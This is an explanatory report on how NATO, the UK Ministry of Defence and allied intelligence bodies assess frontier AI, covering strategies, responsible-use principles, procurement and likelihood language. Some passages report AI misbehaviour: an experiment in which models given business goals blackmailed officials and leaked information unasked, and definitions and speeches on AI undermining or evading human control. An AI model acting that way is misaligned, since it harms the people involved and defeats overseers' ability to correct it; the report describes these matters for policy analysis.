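# How NATO and Allied Defence and Intelligence Bodies Assess Frontier AI

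## Who assesses AI for the allies, and in what kinds of document

NATO and the governments allied with the United States regularly publish judgements about artificial intelligence (AI) and security. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. National defence ministries publish their own plans for military AI, intelligence services cover it in their threat reports, and cyber agencies forecast how hackers will use it. Japan, South Korea and Australia, which are outside NATO but have close defence ties with the United States, publish comparable papers. These bodies answer to different superiors and need approval from different people, so their documents can differ sharply in tone even when their views are similar.

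### The bodies

The North Atlantic Council, at NATO's political headquarters in Brussels, takes the alliance's main political decisions, and every member government has a seat on it. Two strategic commands sit below the Council and its Military Committee. Allied Command Operations plans and runs military operations, while Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares for future ones. According to NATO's *Allied Command Transformation* page, the latter's headquarters of about 750 people analyses security trends, develops military concepts and leads much of the process that turns political guidance into each member's commitments to supply particular capabilities. The command therefore also influences what allies buy.

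The Science and Technology Organization is the alliance's research network, with more than 6,000 active scientists and over 300 projects a year. Its Chief Scientist is the senior science adviser to the Council, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* page. In October 2022, defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from governments, universities, companies and civil society. Its job is to turn the alliance's principles for responsible military AI into practice, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* page.

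Most secret intelligence stays with national services, which divide the work by task. In Britain, the Security Service (MI5) deals with threats at home, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) gathers intelligence abroad. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications. Defence Intelligence, part of the defence ministry, studies foreign armed forces. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, assesses hacking and advises the public on defending against it. Other countries divide the work differently. In the Netherlands, a single civilian service works on threats at home and abroad. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence closely through the Five Eyes partnership.

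Britain's AI Security Institute, which fits none of these categories, is part of the civilian science and technology ministry. It tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and produces much of the British government's public technical evidence about advanced models.

### Four kinds of document

Every member government must accept a NATO strategy. NATO holds no votes, so officials in every committee consult until they have wording that all members can accept. The founding treaty of 1949 does not require consensus. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024), described it as a set of practices that became part of the alliance's culture, and some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies disagreed over the war in Iraq. A statement in an agreed strategy is good evidence of common ground, but an omission is much harder to interpret, because one government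 may have blocked wording that the other thirty-one wanted, or nobody may have raised the matter. The full text is not always public. When NATO leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy in July 2024, the alliance released only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). A national defence strategy needs only one government's approval, so it can be more specific.

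Intelligence bodies write threat assessments, which set out what adversaries can do and intend to do, usually over the next one to three years. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from autumn 2026, covers the period to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Analysts writing these assessments must make definite judgements. In an earlier assessment, from May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, which bind British analysts, also require them to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. The weakness of threat assessments is that they focus on adversaries, so a danger with no hostile person behind it has no obvious place in them and may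 be left out for that reason alone.

Strategic foresight covers longer periods, often 20 to 30 years, and describes several possible futures without choosing one. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised a set of AI scenarios drawn up for policymakers. In one, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, and a mixture of misuse and accident causes serious harm. In another, moderately capable systems spread to many owners, including authoritarian states. According to the summary, the scenarios are "not predictions" and are used to test policies against uncertainty. Foresight papers can cover technology that does not exist yet, so they are the natural place to look for discussion of artificial general intelligence. For the same reason, a drastic scenario in a government foresight paper shows only that officials thought it worth considering, not that they expected it.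 The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* carries the notice "Not a statement of government policy" under its title.

The heads of intelligence services also give speeches. A speech needs no agreement among allies, so a chief can raise a subject years before it reaches any strategy. Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, did this in October 2025 when he spoke about AI that may evade human control. Speeches also reflect new technology quickly. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, forecast in 2026 that by 2028 hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems at scale. But chiefs also speak to persuade companies to fix their systems, ministers to find money and the public to pay attention. They seldom say what evidence supports a claim or how sure their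 analysts are of it. A speech is therefore better evidence of what a service's leader wants people to think about than of what the service has concluded.

Much of the underlying work stays classified. When the NCSC published its May 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden said in a speech reported by Tech Monitor that "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment". Had ministers decided otherwise, the assessment would still have existed, but outsiders would not have seen it. A service's public silence on a subject is therefore weak evidence of what it believes. The silence is somewhat stronger evidence when the service covers related subjects at length year after year, but even then it reflects a decision about what to publish at least as much as a belief.

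### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, applied the term to models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier as newer ones appear. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes frontier AI more loosely as the latest models, which excel at advanced reasoning and at carrying out tasks on their own. The summary of NATO's 2024 strategy contrasts narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, with multi-purpose "frontier or foundation AI models". This wording blurs the difference between frontier models and foundation models, which are any general-purpose models that developers can adapt to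 many uses, including many old or small ones.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a shared official vocabulary for the more speculative terms. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, though the text does not bind or necessarily represent any government. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper house, described the stronger term, superintelligence, in a paper for a January 2026 debate as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. Some US officials use "superintelligence" much more loosely, for advanced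 AI in general.

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and people have no evident way to regain control. An AI system that gives a wrong answer, or disobeys an instruction and is then switched off, does not meet this definition. They distinguish an active form, in which the system itself undermines human control, from a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes nominal. They name three conditions for the active form: the system has the capabilities to defeat oversight, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it with the access it needs to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could even result in human extinction.

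The same glossary has no entry for catastrophic risk, and official documents often use the phrase without defining it. It usually means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of essential systems such as power and finance. A model well short of AGI could give a small group enough help with a pathogen to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers added safeguards to several models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

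That is a case of misuse, where a person intends the harm and AI gives them extra ability, which specialists call uplift. A more common example is a state-linked hacking group that uses AI tools to help it break into computer networks. AI systems can also cause harm that no person intends. In one experiment that the House of Lords Library described, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company and put them under pressure. Some models blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information, although nobody had asked them to. This is called misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use a system.

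The distinction between misuse and misalignment determines where an intelligence service looks. To find misuse, investigators can watch hostile states, criminals and terrorists, as they already do. A misaligned system might belong to a friendly company or to the government's own defence ministry, and there may be no enemy communications to intercept. The categories can overlap because a person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape control.

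### Words for likelihood

British analysts state likelihood in fixed terms. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for the profession, assigns each term a range of probability on a scale called the yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
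| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

"Realistic possibility" is the term most easily misread. It means odds only slightly worse than even, though a casual reader may take it to mean an outside chance. Analysts use words because most intelligence seldom rests on quantitative data and cannot support the precision implied by a figure such as 55%. The guidance also warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hint at a judgement without making one. By that standard, McCallum's remark that AI systems "may" evade human control gives no probability.

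Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can judge an event "likely" with low confidence, meaning that new information could easily change the estimate. Forecasts about AI are prone to such revision because the technology changes quickly. The yardstick is British, and the same English word in another country's assessment may not mean the same range of probabilities.

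Many documents that discuss a risk do not estimate its likelihood, but a four-step scale still allows a rough comparison between bodies. A risk is absent if the document does not mention it under any name. It is named if the document mentions it but gives no view of how it would come about, how likely it is or how much damage it would do. It is assessed if the document gives such a view with reasons. It is acted on if a body commits people, money, tests or rules to dealing with it. McCallum's speech, taken alone, named loss of control. The AI Security Institute has acted on it, with one team that designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another that funds research into keeping them aligned with human intentions. Public documents show only the minimum step a body has reached, because its classified work may have gone further.

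The systems being assessed advanced quickly during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour. They also reported that leading models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By December, the strongest models often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

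## NATO's position: adopt AI quickly and under common principles

NATO argues that its members should adopt AI quickly, together and within the law, because it will probably affect all three of the alliance's core tasks: collective defence, crisis management and security cooperation with partners. Defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy on this basis in October 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The strategy's public summary called AI a "foundational technology". Ministers expected it to strengthen the allies' technological lead but also to speed up the threats they face. They recognised that companies and universities led the field, so the alliance would have to work closely with both.

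The strategy has four aims: to set an example by using AI responsibly, to speed up its adoption in ways that let allied forces work together, to protect allied AI and the Allies' ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups. The threats it describes come mainly from outsiders, who might sabotage allied AI or use their own AI against the Allies. The principles deal with harm that allied AI might cause by itself.

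### The six principles

The allies promised to apply six Principles of Responsible Use to every type of AI, from development to deployment. The 2021 summary gives no military examples, but most of the principles can be illustrated with hypothetical software that searches drone footage for enemy vehicles and suggests targets to an officer.

- Lawfulness: Allies must develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law where they apply. The officer must still check that a suggested vehicle is a military target and that an attack would not cause excessive civilian harm.
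- Responsibility and accountability: People must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it must be clear which humans are responsible. A particular officer approves each attack and answers for it afterwards.
- Explainability and traceability: AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and reviewers must have ways to check it. If the unit hits a farm lorry by mistake, investigators should be able to find the footage and the version of the software that led to the suggestion.
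- Reliability: Each system must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and allies must test its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. Software that passed its tests on summer footage from southern Europe would need new tests before a winter deployment in Norway.
- Governability: A system must do what its makers intended. People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch the system off if it misbehaves. If the software starts marking ambulances as armoured vehicles, its operators can take it offline.
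- Bias mitigation: Allies must try to minimise unintended bias in AI systems and in data. The summary is mainly concerned with bias against personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, so a better example here is face-recognition software at the gate of a base that wrongly flags members of one ethnic group more often than others.

The reliability principle suits a system built for one task. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, which can summarise a report, write code and draft a plan of operations, because no set of tests can cover everything users might ask of it. An ally could comply by approving the model for a few named tasks and testing it on those, but would then have to stop staff using it for anything else.

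Governability is the NATO principle that comes closest to addressing loss of control. It requires allies to keep a means of switching a system off, but makes no provision for that means failing.

NATO's six principles strongly reflect the five that the US Defense Department had adopted a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense. Allied and American rules for military AI were therefore similar in 2021, although Washington has since moved away from shared principles.

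### What changed in 2024

NATO leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. Its public summary opens with generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO considered it "vital" to use these technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The summary leaves open how the alliance should use them. Breaking Defense found the document relatively optimistic about generative AI, despite a weighty passage on disinformation. The strategy's four aims stayed much the same, except that the third now includes managing risks related to the allies' own AI.

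In the third paragraph, the allies state that narrow AI and frontier models differ in their risks, the actors involved and their complexity, without saying what the different risks are. They give frontier models as examples of "emerging AI technologies". They do not name frontier models again, but they repeat that phrase in paragraph 14, where they call the safety concerns arising from such technologies "significant", particularly for military use. Together, the two paragraphs amount to an agreed NATO statement that frontier models raise significant safety concerns.

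That statement is stronger than the summary's general tone would suggest, but the allies' only response in the same paragraph is that NATO should keep promoting responsible use and influence international norms. The paragraph's heading is about interference and hostile use by adversaries, so it is unclear whether the concern is the models' own behaviour or what adversaries might do with them. On the four-step scale, the summary names the safety of frontier models as a risk without assessing it.

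Most of the practical content is in nine desired outcomes. NATO's own bodies are to find more uses for AI, and member states are to take "measurable steps" to integrate it through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which produces each member's capability commitments. The second outcome could do the most to change what national armies buy. Other outcomes include a trained workforce, standards and review procedures, and "interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", which is very ambitious for 32 countries with different suppliers. NATO is also to build up shared testing, help shape international norms, prepare for combinations of AI with other new technologies, and monitor trends in AI, including its risks and its use by adversaries. The 2021 strategy had six outcomes, but its public summary does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell which of the nine are new.

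The revised strategy gives testing much more attention than the 2021 version, in which ministers wrote only that national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions. It calls for an alliance-wide testing and evaluation system that uses centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that works with start-ups. These centres need to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and meets the six principles. DIANA's network had grown to 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* page. The summary also acknowledges that NATO needs to better understand which skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification services exist.

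The 2024 strategy also treats disinformation more broadly. In 2021 the allies worried that adversaries might turn the public against the military use of AI. By 2024 they feared that AI-enabled information operations could affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise its troops in a conflict. NATO also addresses this concern in its work on cognitive warfare. In a news release, NATO (2024) presented AI-enabled disinformation and gender-based violence as new subjects for the strategy.

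Some of the 2021 material has no counterpart in the later summary:

| Subject | 2021 summary | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generative and frontier models | No mention | Use generative AI "as soon as possible"; "significant" safety concerns |
| Testing | National centres "could support" NATO | Alliance-wide testing through DIANA's centres |
| Disinformation | Distrust of military AI | Elections, morale, trust in institutions |
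| Energy use and shortage of training data | No mention | Issues that "merit NATO's attention" |
| Risk or impact assessment before deployment | A firm commitment | No mention |
| Security audits and "stress-testing" of allied AI | Recommended | No mention |
| Effects of AI on critical infrastructure | A source of vulnerabilities | No mention |
| AGI, loss of control, catastrophic risk | No mention | No mention |

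The omission of the commitment to assess risks before deployment is the most notable of these changes, but the commitment may still stand. The allies updated the 2021 strategy without repealing it, and NATO still presents the two documents together as its policy. The full text of the revision may also repeat the commitment.

The same caution applies to the last row, the absence of AGI, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Few governments discussed these subjects in public in 2021, but they were familiar by July 2024, after Britain's AI Safety Summit. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, gives some idea of what staff had in mind while they prepared the revision. Nguyen lists the main challenges as poor data, hostile use, a more complicated cyber threat, further damage to the information space, and technology that was developing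 faster than the rules for it. She also describes AI as "still a black box", which affects the trust of commanders, users and the public. Opacity is one reason researchers worry about losing control of AI, but Nguyen treats it as an obstacle to adoption.

The 2024 summary does call for strategic foresight, including "alternative scenario planning", which could cover these more speculative risks. NATO's technology page describes a foresight programme with a narrower purpose. Under its Strategic Foresight Analysis framework, analysts look for emerging digital technologies that could improve the alliance's capabilities and present a selection to allies. That work is likely to find useful products but is less suited to identifying what might go wrong with them.

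### From strategy to purchases

NATO made its best-known AI purchase in March 2025. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's technology, acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations. The software combines data from many sources for commanders. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses, and large language models among the kinds of AI it uses. By August, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises from Norway, was training staff on it. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), the centre called Maven the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

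The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, one of the fastest in NATO's history. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told the defence publication Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids, which was probably one reason for the speed. The representative added that nine NATO countries had already used Maven to support real operations. After the headquarters had installed it, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley added that AI should support decisions under clear constraints and that staff needed to be careful about the data going in and out.

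In June 2025, three months after the Maven deal, NATO leaders agreed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan for new military technology of all kinds. The plan aims to bring products into service within 24 months "in general". Governments are to simplify their buying procedures, set aside money for innovation and accept more risk. UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reports that a NATO official called the target achievable. It looks modest for software, because Maven took six months to buy and NCIA expected staff to begin using it within another month. At Ankara in July 2026, leaders added a package to help newer suppliers find finance and factory space.

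NATO has since begun using OpenAI's frontier models directly. The company had earlier considered offering its models for the alliance's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. They get access through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders who review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes.

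NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. Tokens are fragments of words and code, and the total counts both those the models read and those they write. The figure indicates heavy use but doesn't measure how much safer the networks became. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in a review run by EU bodies with OpenAI's and other models, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. It gives no such result for NATO. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, presented the work partly as a way to learn what AI models cost to run and how competing products compare. At Crossed Swords, a NATO cyber exercise in 2026, participants also built and tested AI agents in Daybreak, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge.

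### Whether the principles bind anyone

The principles may be too general to restrain anyone. Several depend on the word "appropriate", which the 2021 summary does not define, and the summary sets no penalty for a breach. The principles leave existing legal obligations unchanged, so an army that uses AI to violate the laws of war is acting illegally whether or not it also breaches a NATO principle.

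NATO says standards and testing will turn the principles into working rules. It gave the first part of that work to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose terms of reference require it to write a certification standard and practical toolkits. The people who run AI projects in NATO's own bodies must periodically assess whether they follow the principles, and those bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it. National armed forces can choose whether to use the toolkits. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

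The standard was the most concrete part of this plan. When the board first met in February 2023, it expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, lists that first meeting but no completed standard. The board may have finished without NATO adding it to the timeline. If it has not, the alliance has spent nearly four years on a certification standard for responsible AI. In that time it also bought Maven, a system that supports targeting, and that purchase took six months. When NCIA announced the purchase, it promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the principles or any certification.

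NATO has made more progress on testing. Besides DIANA's centres, it has a test range in Latvia for uncrewed systems, which began its first testing and evaluation campaign in March 2026. The timeline lists no similar campaign for general-purpose language models, the systems that least fit the idea of a well-defined use.

Broad wording has some advantages. Detailed rules written in 2021 would have been no use for language models, while the duty to keep a human responsible applies to them as well as it did to older software. Officials negotiating contracts can also cite the principles when they ask a supplier for test results or a way to shut the system down. But the sceptics have the stronger case so far. The principles commit NATO's own bodies, which largely check their own compliance, and they apply to national forces only as far as each government chooses. A published standard would change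 this assessment, as would a purchase that NATO altered or refused because of such a standard.

### The language of 2026

In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), NATO leaders promised to "harness emerging technology". They were more specific a year later in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, of 8 July 2026, where they stated that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not say whose models these would be or on what terms allies would get them. The declaration doesn't mention the risks of AI or the six principles, but it is so short that it leaves out most of NATO's policies. DCU's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* (2026) counted six clauses, against nearly forty in the Washington declaration of 2024. Because leaders had room for very few subjects, their decision to include the adoption of advanced AI is better evidence of their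 priorities than what they left out.

On 7 December 2026, Secretary General Mark Rutte told reporters in Brussels that NATO was hearing that AI might break its encryption sooner than expected. The alliance had assumed that its encryption would be safe until quantum technology was fully developed, he said, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *Προειδοποίηση Ρούτε* (2026). The previous week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mathematicians and computer scientists had also become uneasy because AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had solved major mathematical problems, and encryption depends on certain problems staying hard. Anadolu's *NATO Genel Sekreteri Rutte*, citing the Financial Times, reported Rutte as saying that the alliance had taken the threat extremely seriously even before the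 NSA's warning.

Rutte's emphasis differed from that of the strategies, which deal mostly with what adversaries might do with AI. He was responding to the pace of AI research itself, including research by American companies that supply the alliance. According to Onalert's *Ρούτε* (2026), he still drew the familiar conclusion that AI is everywhere and decisive, and he argued that the recent fears were one more reason for NATO to keep its lead. He also referred to the principle of keeping humans at the centre so that the alliance retains overall control. He spoke as if this principle already secures that control, and the reports of his remarks do not suggest that he thought NATO might lose it.

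## The UK Ministry of Defence's position: AI as a source of fighting power

Britain's Ministry of Defence agrees with NATO that armed forces should adopt AI quickly, mainly because it believes faster armed forces win. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff, the defence secretary and four senior colleagues wrote that they must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or lose their advantage. The ministry has held this view since 2022. It has also written compulsory rules on who answers for the risks of military AI, a matter NATO largely left to individual governments.

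### The strategy of 2022

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The ministry expected new technology to shorten the time for decisions so much that forces would often have to respond "at machine speed". It planned to introduce mature techniques, which it called "AI Now", in areas such as logistics, maintenance and the analysis of surveillance data. Riskier research, or "AI Next", would go mainly through the ministry's central science programme. More than 200 AI research and development programmes were already under way.

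The strategy describes an early trial in May 2021, when soldiers on an exercise with a NATO battlegroup used machine-learning software to process data about terrain and their surroundings. The ministry reported that the software saved significant planning time and that its results were at least as good as the human team's, but gave no figures.

A companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They overlap heavily with NATO's six. Under human-centricity, officials must consider a system's effects on everyone, including the targets of military action.

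The policy compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a large machine first decide what it should achieve, then deal with electrical safety as they design it. The policy argues that military planners should likewise start with an ambitious idea and solve the safety problems along the way, without "early self-imposed limitations" that new technology would soon make obsolete. The comparison is weakest on predictability, because engineers know how electricity behaves, while the policy lists unpredictable behaviour among the main challenges of AI.

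The ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It also said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This does not require a person to approve every shot, because operators can also exercise control beforehand by setting the limits within which a weapon works. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than any human could react.

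### The digital targeting web

The Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) made speed even more central. Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill led the review as external reviewers, and the government accepted all 62 of their recommendations in June 2025. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a member of the review team called the underlying idea "tempo dominance", meaning that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins.

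The review's best example is the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the army, navy and air force. A naval radar or satellite could find a threat and an F-35 jet could destroy it, according to UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*. A hypothetical attack on a mobile missile launcher might go as follows:

1. A satellite photographs a large vehicle leaving a wood.
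2. A shared data network sends the image and position to every headquarters and unit that could act on them.
3. AI software compares the image with other reports, identifies the vehicle as a probable launcher, and ranks the aircraft, drones and guns that could reach it in time.
4. An officer checks the identification, considers the risk to civilians and chooses whether to attack, and with what.
5. The chosen weapon strikes, and the sensors send back pictures of the result.

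The network and the software speed up the second and third steps, which leaves the officer as the slowest part of the process. Commanders will then be under pressure to shorten the officer's check or replace it with limits set in advance. The 2022 policy permits this replacement if the human involvement suits the context. How much human judgement remains in the web will therefore depend on many separate decisions about particular weapons and situations.

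The government promised to spend more than £1 billion on the web and deliver it in 2027. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), from HRFCA, an association that supports reserve forces and cadets, gives the cost as "up to £1bn". *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that most of the review's targets concerned institutions and processes, and that the web was one of the few capabilities with a deadline. The 2027 date is ambitious, because Chatham House put the average procurement time for projects above £20 million at 6.5 years.

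It is less clear how much of the other money in the review is for AI. Ministers set aside £400 million for a new body, UK Defence Innovation, to fund British companies, and promised to raise total defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027. They left the detailed allocation to a Defence Investment Plan, which they expected to finish in autumn 2025.

### Who answers for the risk

Since November 2024, Ministry of Defence staff have had to follow Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It turns the five principles into instructions and uses "must" for the compulsory ones. The directive covers software that identifies objects in surveillance footage, plans operations or helps manage personnel. It does not cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if their output carries little risk.

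Each project team must give its use of AI a risk rating that combines likelihood and impact. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body with oversight of all defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
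| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Each of the ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that projects have proper checks and that specific people are responsible for each part of a system. When a system moves from developers to a fighting unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. For the targeting web, this should mean that one person is accountable for the training data and another for the decision to put the software into service, in addition to the officer who approves a strike.

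Teams base the level of approval on a rating of residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and "working as intended". This is normal in engineering, where years of tests show how often a valve or a brake fails, but with a frontier model the main uncertainty is often whether the safeguards work. A team that trusts its safeguards too much could give a dangerous system a low rating, and the decision would not reach senior officials.

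Officials would also struggle to meet some of the directive's other requirements when using frontier models. They must document the origin of all data used to train and test an AI system, but the companies that make these models rarely disclose all of that data. Officials must also define the conditions in which the system will operate, which raises the same difficulty as NATO's reliability principle. Project teams may depart from a requirement they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The armed forces may need that flexibility to use commercial models at all, but it means teams could depart from the strictest rules in the cases where outsiders know least about the system.

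The ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. It left the method for rating risks to a second volume and gave staff provisional guidance in the meantime. Every major organisation in the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. In its 2025 report on these officers, the ministry called their work so far "the start of a journey". In June 2026, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviewed the directive's requirements one by one and examined the practical difficulties of applying them.

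### Ambition and practice

Members of parliament were more worried that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025), the House of Commons Defence Committee found "a gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality". It said the ministry too often treated AI "as a novelty", even though AI would soon be a core part of defence. The committee urged the ministry to take more risks, improve its data and computing, and remove obstacles for small companies, such as complicated procurement and slow security clearance for staff.

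Some of the evidence was more favourable to Britain. Simona Soare of Lancaster University cited an estimate that Britain invested twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany, but also said that fewer than one in five start-ups in the sector lasted four years. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, described good people working hard in "a slightly fragmented system". The committee's predecessor heard these witnesses in early 2024, before a general election interrupted the inquiry, so their evidence was nearly a year old when the report appeared.

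The inquiry did not examine whether military AI was safe or accountable, because a House of Lords committee had already studied autonomous weapons. The report therefore mainly urged the ministry to adopt AI faster.

The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on 4 April. Two months later, in the defence review, ministers promised "radical reforms" to a procurement system that two parliamentary committees had called broken.

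The June 2026 letter suggests that much of the gap remained. It called for a "cultural shift" away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI", which is close to what the MPs had found 17 months earlier. It announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on four problems: combining intelligence from many sources, understanding radio and radar signals when an enemy is jamming them, automating parts of military planning, and operating swarms of drones. It gave no budget for the taskforce. It also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI". The ministry had published an AI strategy four years earlier and had planned to refresh it after two years.

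The Ministry of Defence aimed to make frontier models available "as soon as possible across all classifications", which would include secret networks, and to work with the US government on access to American models. It also planned a regularly updated briefing on what frontier AI and adversaries' AI can do. The letter justified the urgency by stating that AI capabilities were doubling every four months and had surpassed "PhD-level intelligence", but it did not explain how either had been measured.

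### The few words on extreme risk

The ministry has written very little about AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The four-step scale gives these results for the documents most directly concerned with AI:

| Document | AGI | Catastrophic or existential risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Named, in a diagram | Named | Named, as reduced human control over military operations |
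| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent, though unpredictable behaviour is a listed challenge |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Absent | Acted on through one rule, without a definition | Absent, though staff must withdraw a misbehaving system |
| Letter to staff, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The strategy includes a diagram of degrees of autonomy. "General AI" appears at the far end, under systems that make independent decisions within goals set by humans. The diagram does not define general AI or give a date for it.

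The strategy's strongest words commit the ministry to considering "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The ministry did not explain what those risks might be or how likely they were. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that commented on earlier drafts, said the commitment reflected its own recommendations. The think tank also proposed an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. The ministry's existing ethics panel had a different job and had not worked on its AI safety policy.

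Elsewhere in the strategy, the Ministry of Defence wrote that "AI is not itself a threat" because it is an enabling technology, though it expected adversaries to use AI to do more harm. That claim is compatible with an existential risk from hostile use or a military accident, but it is hard to reconcile with one from an AI system that itself becomes dangerous.

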